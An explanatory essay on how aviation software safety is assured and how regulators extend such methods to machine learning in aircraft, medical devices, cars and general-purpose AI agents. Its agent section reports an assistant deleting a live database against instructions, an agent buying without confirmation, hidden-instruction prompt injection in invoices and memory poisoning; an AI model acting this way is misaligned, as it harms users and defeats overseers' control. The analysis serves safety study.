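The committee nevertheless considered aircraft software's record excellent. It credited much of this to a safety culture in which engineers pay close attention to detail and welcome criticism. DO-178B may help to create that culture even if some of its checks find few errors. An engineer at a large computer company told the committee that once managers had to spend money on safety, they became more willing to consider better practices in general. Such an effect is plausible but hard to test, because nobody has measured the culture separately from the standard. Rushby lists himself as a committee member in *Sufficient Evidence?*, so the committee's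 conclusions are not independent support for his own.

### Few companies, slow change and similar aircraft

Rushby also considers how much the standards' effectiveness depends on the industry that uses them, which has a few experienced suppliers closely supervised by Boeing and Airbus. He expects experienced companies to follow the purpose of a rule and not just its wording. Close supervision makes it less likely that everyone will overlook a problem between two systems.

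Aircraft change slowly, which gives the committees time to keep up. DO-178B appeared in 1992 and remained in force for about 20 years, or one or two generations of aircraft. Its rules about aircraft requirements remained suitable, but those about programming and testing did not, since programming methods change much faster. Passenger aircraft are also similar enough for one set of guidelines to suit them all.

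Medical devices seem to support this explanation. The FDA estimated in 2006 that there were about 15,000 manufacturers, and worried that small ones might lack the experience to recognise a safety problem. But the standards for medical software also require less evidence than DO-178C does, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the setting from that of the rules. The 737 MAX is another reason not to give the setting too much weight. Boeing had decades of experience and was itself responsible for making the systems work together, yet it misjudged MCAS.

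### Downer's argument from service history

In *Rational Accidents*, Downer (2024) makes the more radical argument that tests and calculations cannot establish the reliability airliners need, and that the industry achieved it another way.

Engineers cannot test one part for a billion hours, so they usually rely on backups. They test each part to a lower reliability target and multiply the parts' failure probabilities. As with separately written programs, the result is wrong if something can disable a part and its backup at once. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes a British Airways 747 that lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean in June 1982. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. The aircraft had flown into volcanic ash, a cause nobody had considered. The engines restarted after it descended out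 of the cloud, and it landed safely in Jakarta.

Tests have a similar weakness, because engineers have to decide which features of the real world a test must reproduce. Boeing designed the 737's fuselage so that a tear would stop at the edge of a panel about ten inches square. In April 1988 an 18-foot section of an Aloha Airlines 737 tore away in flight, killing a flight attendant. Salt water had crept between the layers of metal, and corrosion and fatigue had weakened a much larger area than the design allowed for. *Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) presents the accident as an example of a reasonable engineering belief that turned out to be false. More diligence would not reliably catch such errors, because engineers have no reason to doubt the belief.

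In *The Aviation Paradox*, Downer (2017) argues that the official predictions for new airliners have usually been right because regulators are really relying on the record of earlier aircraft. Manufacturers change their designs very slowly, and they put computerised flight controls and composite materials in airliners only after military aircraft had used them for decades. Millions of flights reveal rare faults that no test would find, and investigators work out the causes. For example, after two de Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, engineers learned that square window corners concentrated stress, which pressure tests had failed to show. Such lessons are often very specific, so they remain useful only if the next aircraft is much like the last.

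The early history of aviation fits this account. According to *Organizing for Reliability*, US law has provided for aircraft certification since 1926. Yet airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, about one for every million miles flown. Downer, in *Book Review*, calculates that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 fatal crashes a year. Certification alone did not make flying safe. Flying later became safer partly because people learned more about aircraft, but also because weather forecasts, air traffic control and pilot training improved.

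### Concorde, reactors and a metro line

If Downer is right, an airliner with a radically new design should be less safe even under the same regulator. Concorde flew at more than twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear. The 14 that entered service made about 50,000 flights in 27 years and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. The Boeing 737 made about 232 million flights in the same period. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners.

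One crash is weak evidence for such a precise comparison. Even if Concorde's true rate had been one fatal crash per million flights, there would have been about a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights. The record suggests that Concorde was less safe, but it is too short to show by how much.

Nuclear reactors are a stronger example of how a regulator can follow much the same procedure as the FAA without getting the same result. Nuclear regulators also combine tests with calculations about backups, but there were only about 400 commercial reactors in 2011, with many different designs. Even if all 400 had run without an accident since the 1950s, they would have logged about 200 million hours, too few to confirm a target of one failure in a billion hours. By the estimates Downer cites, serious meltdowns have happened about once every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, far more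 often than official assessments predicted.

The Paris Métro's line 14 is evidence against the strongest version of Downer's argument. Its safety software was new in 1998 and had no service history, but engineers have reported no bugs in it since the proofs were completed. Proof may therefore replace some of the experience when a function is narrow and engineers can state exactly what it must do. But the railway already had long experience of what keeps trains apart. The argument is more convincing for a whole aircraft, because it is hard to know everything that could happen to one.

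The A320 incident of October 2025 shows why stability matters for software too. The A320 family had made tens of millions of flights, but they could not show that a function Airbus had just added was reliable.

### Outsiders with a reason to insist on safety

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in unexpected ways and are so tightly linked that a small failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Air transport has some of these features, yet he thought it worked well. According to a summary by the internet research group CAIDA, he thought this was because diverse interests and technical changes in the industry support one another.

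Those interests include pilots, who are aboard when an aircraft crashes and have a strong union, and wealthy and powerful passengers, who fly often. Perrow contrasted aviation with merchant shipping, where most victims are poorly organised seamen and customers choose mainly by price and schedule.

*Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (Perrow, 1999) recommends rewarding people who report errors and giving outsiders a larger part in accident investigations. The aim is a network of independent organisations that "keeps the risky system honest". Aviation already has much of this, including the NTSB, NASA's confidential reporting system and the pilots' union. The paper compares whole industries that differ in many other ways, so its evidence cannot show how much each organisation contributes. Perrow also sat on the National Academies committee with Rushby, so their agreement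 about the importance of culture and institutions should not count as independent evidence.

### Whether the market did the work

Manufacturers and airlines lose so much from a crash that they might have made aircraft safe without a regulator. In *Innovation, Engineering Practice, and Product Liability in Commercial Aviation*, Cosgrove (1994) argues from the industry's perspective that aircraft makers improve safety to protect their reputation and the public's trust, not because they fear lawsuits. The Comet was five years ahead of its competitors, but after its accidents the Boeing 707 and Douglas DC-8 took most of the market. Newspapers typically put a major air crash on the front page for five to seven days, although air crashes killed about 130 Americans a year at the time and road accidents about 40,000.

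Airlines are also unusually capable customers. They employ engineers, buy expensive aircraft from a few sellers and can demand information a passenger would never see. Downer thinks manufacturers put up with slow innovation partly because unreliability could ruin them.

But Cosgrove also describes an earlier version of the ground-proximity warning system that Rushby praises. In countries where regulators did not require it, some airlines asked the manufacturer to remove it. Airlines from these countries had many of the accidents it was meant to prevent. They had the same reasons to avoid a crash as airlines that kept the system. They may also have had less money or weaker training, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is good evidence that fear of a crash is not always enough to make airlines keep safety equipment.

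Markets also have trouble rewarding safety that buyers cannot see. The National Research Council points out that a seller may gain little from higher quality if customers cannot recognise it before they buy. The magazine Reason reports that people were arguing about the DC-10's cargo door more than a year before the FAA certified the aircraft in July 1971. Insurers and passengers did not know about the dispute, so they could not act on it. A DC-10 later crashed near Paris after its door failed, killing all 346 people on board. The manufacturer eventually suffered in the market, but neither market pressure nor the regulator had prevented the crash.

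The 737 MAX supports both sides. The grounding cost Boeing many billions of dollars, far more than making MCAS compare two sensors would have cost. A company that foresaw such a loss would have had every reason to prevent it, but Boeing did not foresee it because it wrongly believed that pilots could easily handle an MCAS failure. The loss was also not purely a market penalty, since much of it came from regulators keeping the MAX out of service, for 20 months in the United States. But the FAA had also approved the aircraft, which those who credit regulation have to explain.

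The loss did not solve Boeing's quality problems either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because bolts were missing. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer sees this as a sign that managers had come to put short-term profit ahead of costly engineering caution. He doubts that rules could fully replace that caution. For example, a regulator can demand more scrutiny of a new design than of a light modification, but somebody still has to judge whether a modification is light.

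Lawsuits may even make learning harder. According to Cosgrove, one aircraft manufacturer has periodically reminded its engineers since 1975 not to let the prospect of litigation stop them from writing to one another about safety problems. Engineers were probably tempted to keep such problems out of writing, or the company would have had little need to remind them.

Market pressure explains why aircraft makers care about safety better than it explains how they learned what was unsafe. They relied heavily on shared accident reports and stable designs to learn that, and regulators made every airline act on the findings. No one can say how much each of these factors contributed to the safety record.

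### The conditions in each industry

Judging by the explanations, seven conditions make it easier to produce convincing evidence or learn from failures. The ratings below are broad judgements because products within an industry vary.

| Condition | Aircraft | Railway signalling | Medical devices | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed function | Yes | Yes | Usually, but devices differ greatly from one another | Yes for brakes and steering, less so for driver assistance |
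| Known environment | Mostly, with trained crews and controlled airspace | Yes, on the railway's own track | Partly, since patients and hospitals vary | No, given the range of roads, weather and drivers |
| Slow change | Yes | Yes | Varies | Less than before, because of over-the-air updates |
| Safe fallback state | No, not in flight | Yes, trains can stop | Some devices can switch off, but a pacemaker cannot | Partly, since a car can stop but not instantly |
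| Visible failure | Usually | Usually, though a screen can hide it | Often not | Crashes are visible, but software's part in them often is not |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Few large carmakers, many suppliers |
| Customers able to bear the cost | Yes for airliners, often not for small aircraft | Usually, often with public money | Varies | Yes, when millions of cars share it |

Aircraft have the best record but lack a safe fallback state, so having one cannot be essential. Lacking one makes assurance much more expensive, because an aircraft needs backups that keep it flying after a failure. Railways can manage with less reliable equipment, since a failure usually only delays trains.

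Medical devices have the most trouble meeting two of the conditions, that failures are visible and that producers are few. These problems reinforce each other because a small manufacturer sees few failures in its own devices and depends on reports about other companies' devices.

Cars do not operate in a known environment, and their software now changes quickly. Cost is a poor explanation for their lighter regulation, because even developing the software at Level A rates would add little to the price of each car if a million cars shared it. The United States could afford to require evidence that brake and steering software is safe before cars are sold, but it has chosen to rely on recalls and lawsuits.

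Four industries are too few to show which of the seven conditions matter most, but the missing conditions suggest where a regulator would have to do extra work.

### What a regulator can change

Making failures visible is probably the easiest condition to meet. A regulator can require companies to report failures and install recorders, and a legislature can set up an independent investigator. The results depend on who has to report. American rules for medical devices, for example, still exempt individual doctors.

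A regulator can sometimes require a safe fallback state too, as the FDA did when it insisted on a hardware interlock for the Therac-25. It can keep a product's function fixed by approving it only for a stated use. It can also make the environment more predictable by requiring training, as the FAA did for 737 MAX pilots, but it cannot eliminate the differences between roads or between patients.

Requiring approval for each significant change would slow an industry down, but it would also delay corrections and useful new products. Expensive rules can also reduce the number of producers by keeping small companies out. This would rarely be a sensible aim, since lighter rules for simple medical devices brought in more companies and lowered prices without a rise in serious injuries.

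A government can subsidise customers, as many do for railways, but a regulator cannot make them richer. A regulator also cannot give an industry decades of experience, but it can limit early sales and allow more as experience accumulates, much as an airliner's fleet grows gradually. This works best if the manufacturer keeps the design stable, because each major change makes some of the earlier experience irrelevant.

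## How regulators are extending the rules to machine learning

Some aircraft equipment, medical devices and cars now use machine learning, in which a developer supplies examples and a computer works out how to produce the right answers. The result is usually a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions controlled by thousands or millions of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's answers match the examples closely enough. Even a network with one fixed function, such as finding the runway in a camera image, does not fit the standards for ordinary software.

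### What training does to the evidence

A reviewer can trace any line of ordinary flight software to the requirement it meets. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains that nobody can do this with a weight in a neural network. One weight may affect the answer to almost every image, and no written requirement corresponds to it.

Code coverage is also of little use for testing a neural network. Every image passes through all the network's neurons, its small computing units, so a single test can achieve 100 per cent coverage. MC/DC, the measure required at Level A, measures how thoroughly tests exercise the decisions in the code, but good and bad networks differ mostly in their weights.

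The training data also serves as part of the specification. An engineer can write that the network must find the runway from three kilometres away, but cannot describe every pattern of pixels that depicts a runway, so the training examples have to show what runways look like. If they include no wet runways at dusk, the specification has a gap that a review of the written requirements would miss. Developers therefore need requirements for the data too, such as correct labels and enough examples of each condition. They also have to record which data and which training run produced each version of the network.

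### Why randomness is a different problem

People often blame these difficulties on randomness, but a neural network with frozen weights gives the same answer for the same image, apart from small rounding differences between computers. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the web page of a European AI standards group, refers to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", while Bezzecchi and colleagues reply that a network's outputs are "neither random nor unpredictable". Zietsman also cites non-determinism to explain why DO-178C's methods fail. Zietsman's example is a language model that chooses its words partly by chance, but developers can turn the randomness off.

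The harder problem, which remains even if a network has no randomness, is predicting its answer to an input that nobody has tested. In the thrust-reverser software, a reviewer can see from the code that only the wheel switches and the lever matter, so a few tests can represent all the others. A reviewer can't use a network's weights to narrow the tests in this way, and a slight change in lighting might change the network's answer.

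Rounding still needs attention, because developers train networks on powerful computers and then copy them to much smaller ones in the aircraft. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, show how to set a limit on the difference:

largest error of the copy ≤ largest error of the original + largest difference between them

Suppose a network estimates distance, and its error on the test data must not exceed 10 metres. If the original network's largest error is 8 metres, the copy's estimates may differ from the original's by up to 2 metres. A developer who shows that the copy stays within that limit need not repeat all the original tests.

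### Proposed rules for aircraft

EASA, the European aviation authority, published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. The proposed rules cover AI that helps people make decisions and AI that acts under human oversight, but not AI that acts with little or no human intervention. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), they apply to both supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples paired with the right answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it trains on examples without those answers.

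The proposal is not yet law. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the comment period had closed in March but EASA had not yet responded to the comments. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

EASA (2026) wants evidence that a system works safely within a declared operating domain, meaning the conditions and tasks for which its developer has shown it to be safe. For the runway network, the domain might specify the weather, light, runway types and distance. The developer must show that the data represent those conditions and that the network performs well on examples it did not train on. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, complain that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about the whole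 aircraft into a domain for the network.

A joint committee of EUROCAE and the American body SAE has been working on more detailed guidance since 2019. Its standard, ED-324/ARP6983, adds a process for designing, training and checking the network before developers implement it under DO-178C. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). At that time the committee hoped to publish in June 2026, but in December 2026 the standard was still a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

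The first edition will cover only supervised learning with frozen weights, and only software up to Level C. The committee has not agreed on guidance for Levels A and B, and EASA's guidance initially excludes them too. This limit is sensible, but it depends on the hazard analysis being correct, and Boeing mistakenly rated MCAS "major", which corresponds to Level C.

The FAA has started with individual projects. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that suggests the best cruising altitude. According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, Collins chose this function partly because it was modest. The pilot can ignore the suggestion, so the software is Level D. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence would show compliance, including the network's operating domain, training data and test results.

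The FAA is also concerned that the draft standard emphasises the development process over the finished network. It wants measurements of the network, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when the input changes slightly. The objection is reasonable, because even for ordinary software there is little evidence of how much each required step improves reliability.

### A collision-avoidance network and its safety net

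A network is easiest to check when engineers already know the right answer for every input. TCAS II, the present collision-avoidance system, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS Xu, a newer system for drones, can also give instructions to turn. Its designers calculated a score for each instruction in each situation and stored the scores in a table. The system looks up the current situation and chooses the highest-scoring instruction.

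The table is too big for current aircraft computers. Even after designers reduced the horizontal part about 180-fold, it took up more than two gigabytes, while one current flight management computer has 512 megabytes. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table in less space. The networks get some entries wrong, and a wrong instruction could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

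One way to check them is by proof. A program called Reluplex proved ten safety properties of early ACAS Xu networks, but the computing time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the network. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, instead correct every known error, in four steps:

1. Train the network on the whole table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its instruction with the table's.
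3. Store the correct instruction for each entry it gets wrong.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry and check the stored corrections first. Use the network only if there is no correction.

They tested this on simplified horizontal and vertical systems. The horizontal one uses 40 networks, one for each combination of eight times to closest approach and five previous instructions. Each network covers 32 distances, 41 bearings and 41 headings:

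32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 entries

The 40 networks together cover about 2.15 million entries and get 99.65 per cent of them right, which leaves about 7,500 corrections. The vertical system needs about 800,000 corrections for 36 million entries. With these corrections, both systems match the table at every entry. A less accurate network could also be made to match the table, but it would need more corrections.

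The guarantee applies only to the entries. The 41 bearings are about nine degrees apart, and rounding determines the instruction for any bearing between them. An earlier safety net came with a proof of agreement over whole regions, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and a time to closest approach of zero.

The experiment is also weak evidence that the method saves memory. The horizontal system takes 4.8 megabytes and the vertical one 223, but a plain list of the best instruction for each entry, at one byte per entry, would take only about 2 and 35 megabytes, respectively. The full ACAS Xu has about 1.2 billion entries in each part, more than 20,000 times as many as one of the small horizontal networks covers. Compression might be worthwhile there, but nobody has shown that the safety net would stay small enough.

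The method needs a complete table of right answers, which most uses of machine learning lack. For example, nobody could list every possible camera image and mark the runway in each.

### Runtime monitors and false alarms

Without such a table, developers can add a runtime monitor, like the one that could keep thrust reversers shut in the air. A monitor for the runway network could use the aircraft's measured height to reject a dangerously low descent path, without having to recognise a runway.

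Like separately written programs, the network and the monitor might both fail in the same difficult situation, so it would be wrong to multiply their failure rates. Rushby avoids this problem by considering the chance that the monitor is perfect. A perfect monitor stops every unsafe output, so one can get through only if the network fails and the monitor is imperfect. Whether the monitor is perfect does not vary from one input to the next, so these two probabilities can be multiplied:

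P(unsafe output gets through) ≤ P(network fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

If the network produces an unsafe output once in 1,000 uses, and the monitor has a one-in-100 chance of being imperfect, the chance of an unsafe output getting through on any one use is at most one in 100,000. Reviews and proofs might justify 99% confidence that a monitor with a few hundred lines of code is perfect, but they could hardly justify the same confidence in a network with a million weights.

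Developers still have to estimate the network's failure rate from tests that resemble real use. The monitor also needs the right requirements and trustworthy data. A monitor that relied on the same faulty sensor as MCAS would have let MCAS's commands through.

Rushby mentions false alarms only briefly, but they can make a monitor unusable. Suppose a network makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 decisions. A monitor that catches every such error but also rejects one good decision in 1,000 will raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. Each false alarm disables a working function, and the backup may be less capable. People may also stop trusting the alarms. Christensen and colleagues note that TCAS II's frequent false alerts already add to pilots' workload.

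Engineers may then weaken the protection to reduce false alarms. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed the car to delay emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking during automated driving.

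### Medical devices that change after approval

Medical device manufacturers often want to retrain a neural network as they collect more data, but each significant change normally needs a new FDA clearance. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes that the FDA has accepted in advance in a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes each change, how the manufacturer will make and test it, and what could go wrong. The manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for versions that follow the plan.

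One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors an intensive-care patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release a new version if it passes the agreed tests. If the software turns out to be able to predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the manufacturer cannot advertise this ability under the original plan. The FDA has to review that change because doctors would use the device differently.

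Such a plan depends on good tests. If the manufacturer tries 20 retrained versions on the same patient records and keeps the best, part of that version's score may be due to luck. A better average can also hide worse results for a small group of patients, such as newborns. The plan therefore needs fresh test data and performance limits for each important group.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing a different approach, in which doctors check an AI system less as it treats more patients. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a pilot that began on 5 October 2026. Nolla Health's AI system can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

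| Patients | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Testing 100 patients without a serious error would rule out only error rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence, by the formula for failure-free tests. With 500 patients, the limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. That evidence may be acceptable for acne creams, because the short list limits the harm from a bad choice, but it would be far too weak for drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. A weekly sample could also miss a rare error for months.

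### Operating domains and safety cases for cars

In December 2021 Germany's vehicle authority approved Drive Pilot, a Mercedes-Benz system that could drive in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The driver could look away but had to be ready to take over. The UN regulation behind the approval normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to respond before the car begins to stop by itself.

The car has to detect when it is leaving its operating domain. It can measure its speed accurately, but determining whether the rain is too heavy is harder, and the rain may disrupt the sensors the car needs to do so.

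ISO 26262 mainly concerns malfunctions, but a neural network can miss a pedestrian in fog even when every part works as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers these limitations. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI, including safety requirements for the network and its data, and monitoring after the vehicle is sold. It is voluntary and does not set one acceptable error rate for all networks.

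UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, requires a safety case. For example, a developer might claim that its car avoids pedestrians at night on certain streets. The developer would argue that the network detects them early enough for the car to stop, and the evidence would include tests on recordings from those streets. Once the car is in service, the developer must also watch for signs that the claim is false, such as repeated late detections.

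Rushby thinks a safety case can also cost less than following a general standard, because the developer can leave out unnecessary work. But one developer's argument lacks the collective experience behind a standard, which is a particular concern when the technology is new. UL 4600 partly addresses this by requiring an independent assessment.

UL 4600 is voluntary too, and in the US neither a car nor its driving software needs federal approval before use. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, and some states require permits. A state can take driverless cars off the road, as California did in 2023 by suspending Cruise's permits. In 2022 the EU adopted rules for approving fully automated vehicles, initially for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Its authorities test the vehicle and examine the manufacturer's safety evidence and safety management system. A worldwide UN regulation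 drafted for adoption in 2026 also relies on a safety case.

### What authorities have accepted so far

| | Example | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | The FAA's agreement with Collins on the evidence for its cruising-altitude network | Level D |
| Medical devices | More than 1,200 AI-enabled devices on the FDA's list by 2025 | The FDA classifies the whole device, usually as Class II |
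| Cars | German approval of Drive Pilot | The approval covers the whole driving function and gives no ASIL for its networks |

The agreement with Collins settles how to show compliance but does not certify a product. Progress in aviation has been slower than developers hoped. Warwick reported in *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* that the Swiss company Daedalean expected approval by early 2025 for a network that spots other aircraft. In September 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA's first approvals were still expected by the end of that year. Researchers have shown that existing methods can be used for networks up to Level C, such as one that recognises runway signs, but neither EASA's guidance nor the draft standard yet offers a route to Level A or B.

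The FDA can accept much higher error rates when the alternative is worse. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images. In the trial, the software identified 87.4 per cent of patients with more than mild disease, so it missed about one in eight. But about half of Americans with diabetes were not seeing an eye doctor every year, and a test in an ordinary clinic could find disease that would otherwise go unnoticed.

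## Where the method fails for general-purpose AI agents

The neural networks that authorities have accepted so far do one job each, such as suggesting an altitude or looking for eye disease, whereas users can give a general-purpose AI agent almost any task. Suppose a company gives an agent access to its email, files and payment system and tells it to deal with supplier invoices. This puts money at risk more than lives, but the same model may also be handling a hospital's email, so the aviation method is worth trying on this case.

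### Hazard analysis without a fixed function

Aircraft engineers begin with a list of functions. The agent's closest equivalent is a list of tools: it can read email, send email, open files, delete files and make payments. Engineers can and should analyse each tool for obvious hazards, such as a payment to the wrong account, but combinations of tools are much harder to analyse. Opening a confidential contract is harmless and so is sending an email, but doing both in sequence could leak the contract to a competitor. A ten-step task with five tools has 5¹⁰ possible sequences, nearly ten million, even without considering what the emails and files contain.

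Engineers would also struggle to rate severity. "Delete the old versions" might remove duplicates or destroy the only copy of last year's accounts, and the user types it long after the engineers have finished their analysis. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) mentions an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

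The assurance level that software must meet depends on its worst possible failure. Carmakers can separate steering software from entertainment software, but an agent uses the same model to summarise newsletters and pay invoices. The whole model would therefore need the highest level, and aviation has no accepted way to reach that level even for a small neural network that finds runways.

### Requirements that nobody can complete

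"Pay valid invoices" is too vague to serve as a requirement because it doesn't define a valid invoice. A ten-page definition could still miss cases, and users will also ask the agent to do things the definition doesn't cover, such as negotiating a discount.

Zietsman proposes checking the instructions rather than the model. An agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that its operator writes, stays the same until somebody edits it, so reviewers can check whether it defines success, sets limits and states when it needs another review. Zietsman found that 37 per cent of these documents fall below a basic quality threshold, though the threshold comes from Zietsman's own framework and the figure is only a rough guide. The check takes little effort and would catch careless instructions, but it cannot show that the agent will follow them. Replit's assistant, for example, acted against its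 instructions.

Levy and Perl cite experiments in which small changes in format made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time. Passing one test is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to the same request in slightly different words.

Levy and Perl propose measuring the failure rate from outside the network, so testers do not need to see its weights. Their method makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's confidence in its best wrong answer each time. It then fits a normal curve to those scores and calculates how often the network would choose a wrong answer. On collision-avoidance networks small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates were within 1 per cent of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

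The method is useful for a network with a narrow job, but it needs a defined set of inputs and a clear definition of a wrong answer. A general-purpose agent that handles email has no such set of inputs, because nobody can draw a representative sample of the emails it will receive next year. The scores also do not always follow a normal curve.

### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A fraudster may deliberately look for weaknesses in an AI agent, unlike the bad weather that aircraft software has to handle. For example, the fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice, in white text on a white background, to send the money to a new account. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes experiments in which attackers steered an agent's actions by planting text in its memory or in documents it later retrieved.

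Attackers make an average failure rate almost meaningless. If an agent mishandles one email in a million, a company that receives 1,000 ordinary emails a day would wait nearly three years, on average, for the first mistake. An attacker who discovers an email that the agent mishandles can send it tomorrow to every company that uses the same agent. Neither Rabanser and colleagues' measurements nor Levy and Perl's certificate accounts for attackers.

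### Evidence that expires

Pan and colleagues argue that evidence about an AI system expires when its model, data or tools change. That happens often for agents. METR, a testing organisation, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that it added results for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for four later OpenAI models by April 2026, about one every two months. By contrast, 19 years passed between DO-178B and its successor, DO-178C.

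When a programmer edits one function in an aircraft's software, engineers can work out which tests to repeat. But retraining can change weights throughout a model, so nobody can tell which of the old evidence still holds. The company using the agent may not control when the model changes, because its supplier can replace the model and keep the same product name.

### Accuracy and reliability

Rabanser and colleagues made the most direct attempt to apply the safety engineers' idea of reliability to agents. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 tasks because the rest contained errors.

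The study ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail on purpose and changed the data format. It then calculated twelve measures in four groups.

| Group | What the measures cover | Change in newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (4) | Whether repeated runs give the same result, use the same actions in the same order and cost the same | Little improvement in results |
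| Robustness (3) | Whether accuracy survives tool failures, new data formats and reworded instructions | Already high for failures and formats, modest gains for rewording |
| Predictability (3) | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates good answers from bad | Better match, but separation did not improve on GAIA |
| Safety (2) | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that could do | Far fewer violations |

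The consistency measure shows why accuracy is not enough. An agent that succeeds on a task with probability p scores (2p − 1)² for that task. An agent that always solves 60 per cent of the tasks and always fails the rest scores 1. An agent with a 60 per cent chance on every task is equally accurate but scores only 0.04. The company could learn which tasks not to give the first agent, but it would have to check everything the second one did.

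Accuracy rose substantially over the period, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Two of the paper's six authors, Kapoor and Narayanan, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that markets and regulators can make AI safe.

The overall score probably makes progress look a little worse than it was. It leaves out safety, where the newest models did much better, because an average would hide rare disasters. It also includes two kinds of robustness that had little room to improve. The poor consistency is harder to attribute to how the score was built. The safety result is encouraging but rests on a small test. An agent that broke no rule in 130 runs (26 tasks, five times each) could still have a violation rate of up to about 2 per cent.

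Rabanser and colleagues accept that a model capable enough never to fail would automatically be reliable, but they think current agents are far from that point.

Tests of later models mostly measure success, not consistency. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents inside the company. The agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help (reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen, 2026), but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models.

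### From failed tasks to catastrophes

METR measures a model by its time horizon, the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. The length is the time a skilled person would need, not the time the agent takes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. If an agent fails at a constant rate λ, the rate follows from the horizon:

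e^(−27λ) = 0.5

λ = ln 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.026 failures per hour

That is one failure in about 39 hours of human-equivalent work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a constant failure rate because it fitted METR's early data well. A constant rate also implies that an agent can achieve 99 per cent success only on tasks about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time, or 23 minutes here.

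The assumption that agents fail at a constant rate may be wrong. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data and found that failures became less likely as a task went on. That convinced Ord, who withdrew the assumption in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data are not enough to tell whether the rate falls within individual tasks. If some tasks are harder than others, each could have its own constant rate and the rate across all tasks would still appear to fall.

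For a one-hour task, a constant failure rate gives a 2.5 per cent chance of failure, while the falling rates Hamilton found for the best models would give about 3.5 to 9 per cent. The horizon is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in the human task times could move METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.

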